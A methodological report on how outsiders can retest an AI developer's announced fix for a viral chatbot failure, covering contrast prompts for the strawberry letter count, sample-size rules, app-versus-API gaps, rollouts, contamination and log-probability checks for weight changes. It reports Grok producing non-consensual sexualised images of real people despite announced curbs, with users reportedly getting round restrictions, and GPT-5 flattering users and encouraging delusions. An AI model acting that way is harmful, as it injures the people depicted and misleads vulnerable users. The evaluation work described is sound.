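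Most of the other reasoning models' scores still varied widely when only the numbers changed. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 got 59 per cent right. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 0.3 per cent, despite scoring 94 per cent on a benchmark of much harder mathematics. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may solve all the versions easily. But the results show that average scores can rise a lot while scores on some variations stay as low as before.

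### Surroundings that bring a fault back

A fix can also survive every rewording but fail when other text surrounds the question. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school maths problems in seven ways. Six of these leave the right answer unchanged: paraphrase, typing errors, new layout, irrelevant sentences, long padding, and contradictory instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, and the model should point this out. Each type of change has five levels, which in most cases run from mild to severe.

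Paraphrasing and layout changes hardly affected the stronger models. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98 per cent of the unaltered problems right. On a measure that gives heavier changes more weight, it scored at least 96.5 per cent with paraphrases, typing errors, layout changes, irrelevant sentences and padding. The smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 89 per cent to 68 with irrelevant sentences and to 65 with padding. All four models in the study fell below 80 per cent of their starting accuracy at some level of contradictory instructions. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the four pointed this out only 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and otherwise mostly calculated an answer.

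Rewording alone is therefore too easy a test for a capable model. None of the four was among the strongest models available in August 2026, but newer models have shown a related weakness. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that each contained a hidden impossibility, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, along with numbers that made the request look like a calculation problem. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 55 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for GPT-5.5. Scores tended to be lower when requests contained more irrelevant numbers. These results overstate how often the models would fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept the requests that a strong model had already got wrong.

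The models often failed to use knowledge they had. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task, models that had just failed usually got it right. Some also mentioned the impossibility in their answer to the original request but carried on anyway. A tester who asks "Does a car have to be at the car wash to be washed?" will therefore learn little about whether the fix works.

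Surrounding text can also help a model pass. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare car wash question wrong 20 times out of 20. Adding a profile of the user, including the model of the car and where it was parked, raised the score to 30 per cent. A framework that made the model state the task before answering raised it to 85 per cent. A model that passes with a helpful prompt may still fail without it, so a fix needs testing both with and without the prompt.

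### Are the altered prompts fair?

A developer could reasonably object that many published tests use altered prompts that are harder than the original, or unclear, so a wrong answer proves nothing about the fix. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, warn that when models write the test questions, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key can look like a failure of the model being tested. They use only questions with checkable answers and let the model that writes them verify the answers with web searches and code.

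Golsefid screened the altered maths problems automatically. The checks confirmed that the original numbers were still there. For most kinds of change, one model also checked that the new text still implied the old, and another judged whether the meaning had survived. Of 5,673 candidates, 1,200 failed, or about a fifth. These variants were carefully generated, so a handful that someone improvises for a social media post probably includes a bad one. Language models did much of the screening, which is a weakness, and Golsefid recommends comparing a sample with human judgements.

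For CORE-100, five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and at least four had to agree on the right choice. Two other people compared the versions side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers discarded one scenario because it assumed that a jeweller would not replace a watch battery, although many do.

The earlier part of the same study did not go through this process, and one of its questions shows why the process is needed. The question, a sibling of the car wash question, concerns someone with a flat tyre who lives 80 metres from a tyre shop. The researchers count "drive" as correct. But driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and they list it elsewhere as an example of something a hidden requirement rules out, so "walk" may have been a reasonable answer.

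Scoring can also be unfair. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade answers and told it about the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the requirement no longer applied. It made no mistakes when given only the question and the right answer for that version, so each contrast test needs its own answer key.

Human baselines help show whether a question is clear. Opper had 10,000 people answer the viral car wash question with two buttons and no further context, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". The trained raters for CORE-100 met the hidden requirement 96 per cent of the time, though that figure is somewhat generous because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Much of the gap probably comes from the raters taking more care. Neither number is a pass mark for a fix. A calculator that was only as accurate as the average person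 would be broken, and a developer who announces that a model can now answer a question is promising more than 71.5 per cent accuracy. But if people split evenly on an altered prompt, testers should remove it from the test set.

Letter counting avoids most disputes about meaning, because a short program can supply every right answer, but difficulty is still a problem. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that matching test words for length was not enough, because the count could still be guessed correctly 59 per cent of the time from how many of a word's letters were repeats. The researchers then used only words of six to nine letters with exactly two repeats, and balanced the right answers between one, two and three. After that, guessing from the number of repeats was right only 27 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer.

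### A test set for the strawberry failure

Letter-counting tests need words with different correct counts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several small models from the Gemma and Qwen families usually gave the same count, typically one, whatever the word. They would have scored highly on a test set full of words with one r.

Misspellings make good contrast tests. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 leading models answered the plain strawberry question correctly but could still fail on slight variations. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the prompt included a distracting parenthesis. These examples came from only a few attempts, so they give no failure rate. In an example from *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a reasoning model spelled out "strawberrry"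 and correctly counted four r's, but wrongly stated along the way that the normal spelling has two. A memorised fix would produce the reverse, with the normal spelling counted correctly and the altered one miscounted.

The following set compares three possibilities. With a genuine fix, the model counts letters reliably. With a memorised answer, it has learned to say "three" to questions that resemble the viral one. With an output filter, the model is unchanged and usually finds two r's in "strawberry", but software corrects that mistake in English replies. "Unreliable" means the old fault is still there, so the answer may be right or wrong.

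| Prompt | Genuine fix | Memorised answer | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many r's are in "strawberry"? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Go through the word strawberry and tell me the total number of r's. | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| I bought 2 punnets of fruit for £5. How many r's are in "strawberry"? | 3 | Probably 3 | 3 |
| ¿Cuántas erres tiene la palabra inglesa «strawberry»? | 3 | 3 or 2 | Probably 2 |
| Make a table of apple, strawberry and melon, with the number of r's in each. | 0, 3, 0 | Strawberry may go back to 2 | Strawberry may go back to 2 |
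| How many r's are in "strawberrry"? | 4 | Probably 3 | Unreliable |
| How many a's are in "strawberry"? | 1 | Possibly 3 | Unreliable |
| How many r's are in "cranberry"? | 3 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| How many r's are in "refrigerator"? | 4 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| How many r's are in "pineapple"? | 0 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| How many r's are in the made-up word "brarrivort"? | 4 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
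| Add ten to the number of r's in "strawberry". Reply with the result only. | 13 | 13 or 12 | Probably 12 |
| Write a sentence in which a child wrongly says that "strawberry" has two r's. | The sentence as requested | The sentence as requested | A refusal, or a child who says "three" |

The first two prompts should succeed under all three explanations, so they only confirm that the announced fix is live. "Strawberrry" is the best test for a memorised answer. Dropping an r to make "strawbery" would be a poor choice, because the correct answer, two, is the same as the old mistake. "Cranberry" has a similar drawback, because a model that has learned to answer "three" for any berry would get it right. That model would probably get "refrigerator" wrong.

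The last two prompts test the filter. A filter that looks for the word "strawberry" and a count of r's would let through a reply of "12", which contains neither. The sentence about the child tests for the opposite error, since the user wants the wrong count there and a filter that blocks or corrects it will spoil a good answer.

Replies vary from one try to the next, so the judgement should rest on the pattern across the set rather than on a single wrong answer. If the model answers every rewording of the viral question correctly but makes mistakes on "strawberrry" and the other words, that suggests a memorised answer. If the old count of two also reappears in its replies to the Spanish question and the sum, a filter becomes more likely. A product that sends every letter count to a small program could pass all the tests.

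The results can also help testers choose what to ask next. Huang and colleagues compare failures with the most similar questions that the model gets right, to find where a fault stops. If ChatGPT counted the r's correctly in "cranberry" but not in "refrigerator", a tester could try "raspberry" and "elderberry", then "refrigerate", which also has three r's. If the model got both berries right but "refrigerate" wrong, that would suggest the fix covers only fruit names. If it got all three right, that would suggest it still fails on words with more than three r's.

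## How should an outsider run a retest, and what can mislead it?

A good set of altered prompts can still give a misleading result. The tester may try each prompt only once, not know how the product behaved before the announcement, or use an account that hasn't received the change. Avoiding these mistakes mostly takes preparation before the retest begins.

### A protocol

1. Save the original failure. Copy the exact prompt, any earlier messages in the conversation, the whole reply and the date. Note the product, the model name in the menu, the subscription plan, the country, and whether web search, memory and reasoning were on. The reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also asks whether the researchers used an app or an API, and whether each prompt started afresh or continued a conversation.

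2. Get a baseline. Replies collected before the fix are best, but few people have them, because nobody knows that a fix is coming. The next best source is an older snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model that a user can request by name. OpenAI often keeps models in its API after removing them from ChatGPT. Reopening an old ChatGPT conversation doesn't work, because when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to newer models.

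3. Write the variants and the scoring rule before looking at any new replies. Otherwise it is tempting to keep trying until something breaks. If each of 20 variants has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 64 per cent. Someone who posts only that one has shown very little.

4. Add control prompts from outside the failure family. These should be about as hard as the test prompts but have nothing to do with the fault. For letter counting, they could be short sums and logic puzzles. The model should get some of them wrong at first, since a perfect score leaves no room to improve.

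5. Ask every prompt several times, each time in a new chat, with memory off. Mix the test prompts and controls in random order, so that a change in the service halfway through doesn't affect only one group.

6. Test the app and the API separately, and don't pool the results.

7. Publish every reply, including the correct ones, with the dates and settings.

The second step can go wrong because some API names, usually ending in "latest", point to whichever version the developer currently prefers. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how OpenAI's models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025 and compared their results with another project's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and encouraging delusions outnumbered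 helpful ones such as disagreement by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar ratio.

According to its notes for 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to improve its responses to people in distress. That may explain the reversal, though the notes mention only a rollout in ChatGPT. Either way, someone who used that name in October to check how the model behaved in August would have got the wrong answer. Statistical tests can sometimes detect such a switch, but using a dated snapshot avoids the problem.

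### How many tries are enough?

Suppose a model fails a prompt with probability p, and each try is independent. The chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and might conclude that there never would be any. They give it for more than 30 cases. For shorter runs, the exact formula is better:

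| Correct answers in a row, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

So 30 clean answers still allow a failure rate near 10 per cent. A screenshot of one correct answer rules out almost nothing.

A short run is more informative if the tester knows how often the old version failed. If it failed 20 times out of 20, even five correct answers in a row are good evidence of a change. But if it already answered correctly 70 per cent of the time, it would give five correct answers in a row about one time in six without any fix, and ten in a row about 3 per cent of the time.

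The tester also has to decide whether to repeat a few prompts many times or ask many prompts a few times. Thirty clean answers to the viral prompt put an upper limit on the failure rate for that prompt alone. Clean answers to thirty different prompts, each asked once, put an upper limit on the average failure rate across the failure family, if the prompts are a fair sample of it. That test could still easily miss a few prompts in the family that always fail.

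If you ask ten prompts three times each, the 30 answers are not independent. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put each of their test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five times. In the apps, two answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 per cent of the time. If repeats agree that often, asking ten prompts three times each provides little more evidence about the whole family than asking each once. Even if none of the 30 answers shows the failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is closer to 26 per cent than to 10. It is usually better to start with many prompts and a few repeats, then repeat the ones that gave mixed results.

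### Reuters' retest of Grok

In January 2026, Grok caused an outcry by producing large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and of some children, without their consent. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the social network X announced measures on 14 January to stop "the Grok account" from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. That account posts publicly on X, but people can also use Grok as a private chatbot. The quoted sentence doesn't mention private use, although Bloomberg's opening line describes a block on the chatbot as a whole.

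Nine reporters tested the chatbot, as Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* reported on 3 February. They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the person hadn't consented, or was shy, or had been abused. The longer text in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results of two rounds:

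| Dates | Requests | Images produced | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70–90% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% | 53–80% |

The rate fell by 14 points, which looks like progress. The standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.818 × 0.182 / 55 + 0.674 × 0.326 / 43) ≈ 0.088

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from a rise of about 3 percentage points to a fall of about 32. That range includes both no change and a large improvement, so the results don't establish whether anything changed. Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to have a four in five chance of detecting a real fall from 82 to 67 per cent.

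Even this interval is probably too narrow. One reporter sent Grok several requests about the same colleague, each more extreme than the last. If Reuters counted such requests separately, its trials weren't all independent, because a chatbot that has complied with one request may be more likely to comply with the next.

The evidence that the fault persisted is much stronger. Grok complied with about two thirds of the requests in the second round, and the low end of that interval is above half. In the first round it produced 17 images after reporters said they would use them to degrade the person. The sample is large enough to show that the chatbot could still produce such images two weeks after the announcement.

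The test can't show how much the curbs changed the chatbot, because there is no baseline from before the curbs were announced. The first round also started on the day of the announcement, when the changes may not have reached every user. X and its sister company xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the rounds.

Not all the failed requests were refusals. Grok produced no suitable image in 24 cases across both rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In other cases it gave no reply, showed a generic error or produced pictures of different people. Safeguards may have caused some of these failures and ordinary faults others, so temporary server problems at xAI could account for part of the fall.

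Reuters also found that the public Grok account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images. The change therefore seems to have worked in the place X named, while the chatbot still had the fault. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined identical or nearly identical requests, which shows that a chatbot could pass the test. This comparison does not control for changes over time.

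A smaller test would have given the opposite impression. In *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais describes a Euronews test on 20 January in which Grok did not produce the requested sexual image and replied that xAI had put blocks in place. But at the rate in Reuters' second round, a single request would fail about one time in three. Grok's reply is weak evidence that the blocks work, because a chatbot can repeat a company's announcement whether or not they do. The European non-profit AI Forensics found that users could get round the restrictions by using Grok's own website or its image tool.

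### The prime-number dispute

In an earlier case, the researchers had plenty of data, and more wouldn't have helped. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 by asking each whether 500 different numbers were prime (divisible only by themselves and one). The March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent. In Fortune, Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, reported the drop as 98 per cent to 2, and many users took it as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

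The original test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated it with 500 non-prime numbers, each the product of two primes. They chose numbers in the same range and left out any with factors below 30, so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", whatever the number, and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither version usually checked. In one reply, the March version listed the possible divisors correctly but then said, without testing them, that none divided the number.

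Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the default guess had changed and that the test gave no evidence of lost ability. The original experiment had a baseline, fixed snapshots and a large sample, but no questions whose correct answer was "no".

The results for GPT-3.5, an older model, are more relevant to a supposed fix because its accuracy on the same primes rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. If its failure to recognise primes had gone viral that spring, someone retesting it in June would have found the fault nearly gone. But according to Narayanan and Kapoor, GPT-3.5, like GPT-4, had only switched its default guess, though in the opposite direction. A retest therefore needs contrast tests, including some where the old wrong answer is correct.

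Chen and colleagues also tested programming, where their scoring rule gave a misleading result. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped even correct programs from running. In a revised version of the paper that August, they removed the marks before scoring, and GPT-4 did better in June than in March. A letter-counting test could go wrong in the same way if the scoring software accepts "3" but not "three".

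Critics could find these problems quickly because Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the models' replies, not just the two percentages.

### App and API results differ anyway

Different results from the app and the API can indicate a patch in the app, but the results can also differ without one.

Wang and colleagues compared seven chatbot systems with the closest matching API models between March and May 2026. They used several accounts on the same plan, with clean browser profiles and no memory, and sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other so that an update between the two was unlikely. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, but the gap varied a lot. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense sentence completion, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94 per cent through the API and 75 per cent in ChatGPT. On questions about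 social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better in ChatGPT.

The researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same model, so some of the gap may come from different weights. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests hardly changed the average gap, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points for the five models they tried. In one case, it lowered GPT-5.3 Instant's API score on another benchmark from 88 to 63 per cent, further from the app's 91. Pasting a leaked system prompt into the API is therefore a poor substitute for testing the app.

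A tester also can't measure the gap between the app and the API once and correct for it later, because it can change between model versions. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 health questions to two versions of GPT, three times each, through the app and the API. GPT-5.3 asked users for more information in 76 per cent of replies in the app and 54 per cent through the API. With GPT-5.4 the order reversed, to 52 per cent in the app and 77 per cent through the API. The medical content of the answers differed much less than their style. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which included GPT-6 Luna in its comparison, found lower hostility scores through the API than in the apps, although its researchers had thought the apps might have stronger safety restrictions.

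Control prompts also help when comparing the app with the API. If the app scores 40 points higher than the API on letter counting but only 2 points higher on sums, something in the app is probably helping with letter counting. If the gap is about the same on both, the tester has learned only that the app and the API differ.

### Rollouts and routing

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT users on 7 October 2026 and started on free accounts the next day, so anyone who retested on a free account on the 7th was testing the old model. Different parts of ChatGPT can also use different models within a single account, and that difference can last much longer. On 17 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 in the Work and Codex parts of ChatGPT but kept the existing models in ordinary chats.

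A change may reach some accounts later than others, so a tester can repeat the test a week or two later, preferably from a second account. If the failures disappear between the two dates, a delayed rollout is a likely explanation. An account that hasn't received the change can also serve as a baseline.

Pu and colleagues used the release notes to choose when to test. They collected their main results between 1 and 22 April, after OpenAI's latest announced update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and before it released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. This timing protects against announced changes, but developers also make unannounced ones.

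The choice of account may matter less when the plan is the same. Wang and colleagues put 200 questions to ChatGPT's Instant model from three accounts on the same plan, and it answered 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 per cent correctly. Chance could explain those differences, and the differences for Claude and Gemini were even smaller. But they tested only one plan for each company, and a correction that affects a single kind of question might not show in an overall score.

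Routing can change the model from one message to the next, and a change in wording can trigger the switch. Pu and colleagues also tested Health, a part of ChatGPT for medical questions. They selected it manually for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight all concerned someone else's health. A tester who changed "I have chest pain" to "my father has chest pain" might switch to a different part of the product while believing they had changed only the wording.

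Repeating a prompt many times can use up the account's allowance, and later replies may then come from a smaller model. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions every three hours and waited two hours whenever they reached a limit. Someone testing by hand should stop when a limit notice appears and leave out any replies that came after it.

### Memory

Someone who has already corrected ChatGPT about "strawberry" should retest in Temporary Chat, which keeps the conversation separate from long-term memory, because past chats can influence new answers. Health didn't offer Temporary Chat when Pu and colleagues tested it, so they started a separate conversation for each question and deleted it straight afterwards.

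Web search and other tools can also bring outside information into a retest. Wang and colleagues switched them off in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't in Gemini, so they added an instruction not to search, which Gemini may not always have followed. Search makes repeats less comparable even when it doesn't find the answer to the viral question. When Pu and colleagues repeated a health question in the same product, the two replies shared only about 17 or 18 per cent of the web pages they cited.

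Turning everything off makes a test easier to interpret but less like ordinary use. Some faults may appear only when memory is on. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lungs. A clean session couldn't reproduce such a fault. If the original failure happened in a long conversation or in an account with saved memories, the tester should recreate those conditions in a second test and use the same made-up user profile for every run.

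### General improvement or a targeted fix?

A new model may get the viral question right because it is better at most things. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model a week after the strawberry post, so anyone who compared answers from April and mid-May was comparing two different models.

Controls can separate a specific fix from general improvement. Suppose a model's score on letter counting rises from 40 to 80 per cent, while its score on the controls rises from 50 to 65. Letter counting improved by 25 points more than the controls, which suggests that something helped with letters in particular. If both had risen by about 40 points, there would be no reason to credit a special fix.

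This calculation assumes that without a fix both scores would have risen by the same amount, which is only roughly true. Some skills improve faster than others, and a score that starts at 95 per cent can't rise by 40 points. Using several kinds of control reduces the risk of relying on one whose score changes unusually.

It may not matter to users whether the developer fixed a fault deliberately or it disappeared because the model improved generally. If the new model counts letters reliably in every context, the fault is gone either way. The distinction matters more when judging the developer's announcement, or when guessing whether the company could correct the next fault as quickly.

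### When the viral prompt becomes training data

A failure that attracts enough attention can disappear without anyone fixing it. People post the question, explain the right answer and discuss why chatbots get it wrong. If a developer later trains a new model on those pages, the model may learn the answer. Researchers call this contamination, because the test question has leaked into the training data. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed contamination among three hard problems in evaluating language models.

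The result can look exactly like a deliberate narrow fix, and even the developer might not know why the viral prompt now works.

Dates can sometimes rule out contamination. If a model's initial training data ends before the question went viral, it can't contain the discussion that followed. But the developer may have added the question in post-training, or the product may find the answer through web search.

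New questions are the better protection. For their programming test, Chen and colleagues chose the 50 latest easy problems from a practice website, and the first public solutions to those problems dated from December 2022. Testers of a letter-counting fix can do this more easily, by inventing a new word in seconds and counting the letters themselves.

New questions become less reliable for retesting once the tester publishes them. If a list of failed variants spreads online, the next model may learn those answers too, and a later retest would overstate its progress. This conflicts with the advice to publish transcripts, so one solution is to publish most of the prompts and keep a comparable set private for the next retest. The tester can also post a cryptographic hash of the private set, a short code computed from its text. When the tester releases those prompts, anyone can recompute the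 code and confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results. Where the product allows it, opting out of training on the test chats also helps.

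## Can an outsider detect that the weights changed?

A retest shows how a product behaves, so it often can't distinguish a retrained model from the old one with a new instruction added to its prompt. Researchers have developed another kind of test that checks whether the model behind an API is still the same, without testing for the fault. Much of this work is meant to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly serve a cheaper one, but the same tests can compare the model before and after an announced fix.

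An outsider's options depend on what the API returns. Every API returns text, and some also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. Log probabilities are much more sensitive to small changes than text is. If an update moves a token's probability from 50 to 51 per cent, its log probability rises from about −0.69 to about −0.67, and a few requests may be enough to show it. Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need tens of thousands of replies to notice.

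### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a test that needs almost no text:

1. Send the API the single letter "x". Ask for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
2. Repeat this, for example ten times, and average the log probability of each candidate.
3. Do the same at a later date.
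4. For each candidate, find the difference between the two averages, ignoring the sign. The average of these differences is the test score, S.
5. Pool all the replies, split them at random into two equal groups, and calculate S again. Do this many times to see how large S gets by chance.

The repeats are necessary because log probabilities vary even when nobody has changed anything. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different processors.

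Suppose three candidates average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in March, and −0.56, −1.10 and −3.02 in April. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02, so S, their mean, is 0.06. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a score at least that high, chance is a poor explanation.

To measure how small a change the test can find, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five small models with public weights and made 58 altered versions of each. Some had extra training on between 1 and 512 example conversations, while others had some weights deleted or random noise added. The researchers then compared three methods:

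| Method | What it compares | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | Correct answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 95 per cent intervals for the top two methods overlap a lot, so tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is cheaper. The costs are based on prices for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

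Chauvin and colleagues report that tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which here means one adjustment of the weights after one example conversation. Ordinary training adjusts almost all the weights, so training on any subject slightly changes the response to "x". The tester therefore doesn't need to know what the developer was trying to fix.

The method is worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adjustment to add to them. In one of the five models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a single ordinary step, and matching one ordinary step took 256 LoRA steps. A developer who used LoRA for a quick correction might therefore escape detection.

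#### Watching live models

Continuous monitoring has to be less sensitive than these results suggest. An hourly test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year for each model. For live use, the researchers therefore flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They monitored 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses OpenAI's dated snapshots as a baseline, although small changes would have fallen below the detection threshold.

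The researchers asked some providers about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Someone checking one announced fix can use a lower threshold, because a single planned comparison produces far fewer false alarms than thousands of hourly ones. But someone must have recorded the model's log probabilities before the announcement. Recording them costs 14 cents a year per model.

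### The signature of the last layer

Tracking can show that something changed but not what. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes a method that can sometimes narrow it down by examining the model's last layer.

By the time a model reaches its last layer, it has turned the input into a list of d numbers, h. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

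scores = W × h

Software then converts the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary has v tokens, W has v rows and d columns. In large models, d is much smaller than v, so the scores can't vary freely. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and Finlayson and colleagues estimated d at about 4,096. Its possible outputs therefore filled only a 4,096-dimensional slice of a 100,000-dimensional space, and W alone determined which slice.

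For example, suppose a model has only three tokens, A, B and C, and h is a single number. If the weights in W are 3, 1 and 0, the scores are 3h, h and 0. Converting the scores to log probabilities shifts all three by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. The gap between A and C is 3h and the gap between B and C is h, so the first gap is three times the second whatever the prompt.

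Suppose one prompt gives gaps of 3 and 1 before an announced fix. If it gives 1.5 and 0.5 afterwards, the output has changed but still follows the rule. The last layer is probably the same, and the change happened earlier, in the input or in other weights. If the gaps are now 3 and 2, the last layer has changed, because no value of h could have produced them with the old W.

For a real model, the tester has to learn the rule from examples. This takes d independent outputs, because every other output is a weighted combination of them. Each output must cover the whole vocabulary, but APIs show only the top few candidates. Finlayson and colleagues got round this with logit bias, an API setting that raises the scores of chosen tokens. They used it to push a few tokens at a time to the top of the list, then calculated the original probabilities. They estimated this would cost about $400 to $2,700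 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on how much the API's answers vary.

They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. An output from one copy matched that copy's signature but not the signatures of the copies saved just before and after it.

Finlayson and colleagues interpret the possible results like this:

| Log probabilities | Signature | Likely explanation |
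|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in a limited, structured way | A LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

Replacing the whole model would also change the signature. The LoRA row is more a proposal than a working test, since the researchers left an efficient way of recognising such updates to future work. LoRA also often leaves the last layer unchanged, as it did in TinyChange, where it altered only the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. Such an update would belong in the second row, along with a new hidden prompt. The signature therefore can't distinguish an added instruction from a small correction to the weights, which is the distinction that matters most here.

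A provider could also fake this signature. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes one that is much harder to fake. It relies on a model's outputs lying on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. But an outsider can't realistically measure a large model's ellipse. The requests alone would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the calculation would take thousands of years for a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers suggest that providers could give the ellipse's details to a trusted third party, who could then confirm which model produced an output.

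#### Do current APIs still allow these methods?

Some models return log probabilities, but most of the ones people use in ChatGPT do not. When Chauvin and colleagues tested 710 endpoints in 2025, 23 per cent returned them, for between 5 and 20 candidate tokens. These included all of xAI's available models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. OpenAI still listed dated snapshots of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in August 2026.

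OpenAI's newer models give less access to log probabilities. In spring 2026, developers shared results in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum. With reasoning switched off, they got log probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but several of these models returned a server error when asked for more than one candidate. They could get none from "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", the closest API equivalent of ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI announced the strawberry fix, so log probabilities couldn't have shown whether that fix changed the weights.

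The signature method also needs logit bias. The unofficial developer guide *openai chat completions* lists that setting as unavailable on OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. The guide isn't fully reliable, because it also lists log probabilities as unavailable on GPT-5.1, where the forum users obtained them. Still, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are probably good starting points for trying the method on an OpenAI model.

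### Tests that need only text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the replies themselves. In their main experiment, they had two versions of a model each continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts about ten times. They then compared pairs of continuations of the same extract, character by character or token by token, and counted the positions where the two matched.

This gives three average similarities: between pairs of old replies, between pairs of new replies, and between old and new replies. The test combines them into a distance:

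distance = old with old + new with new − 2 × old with new

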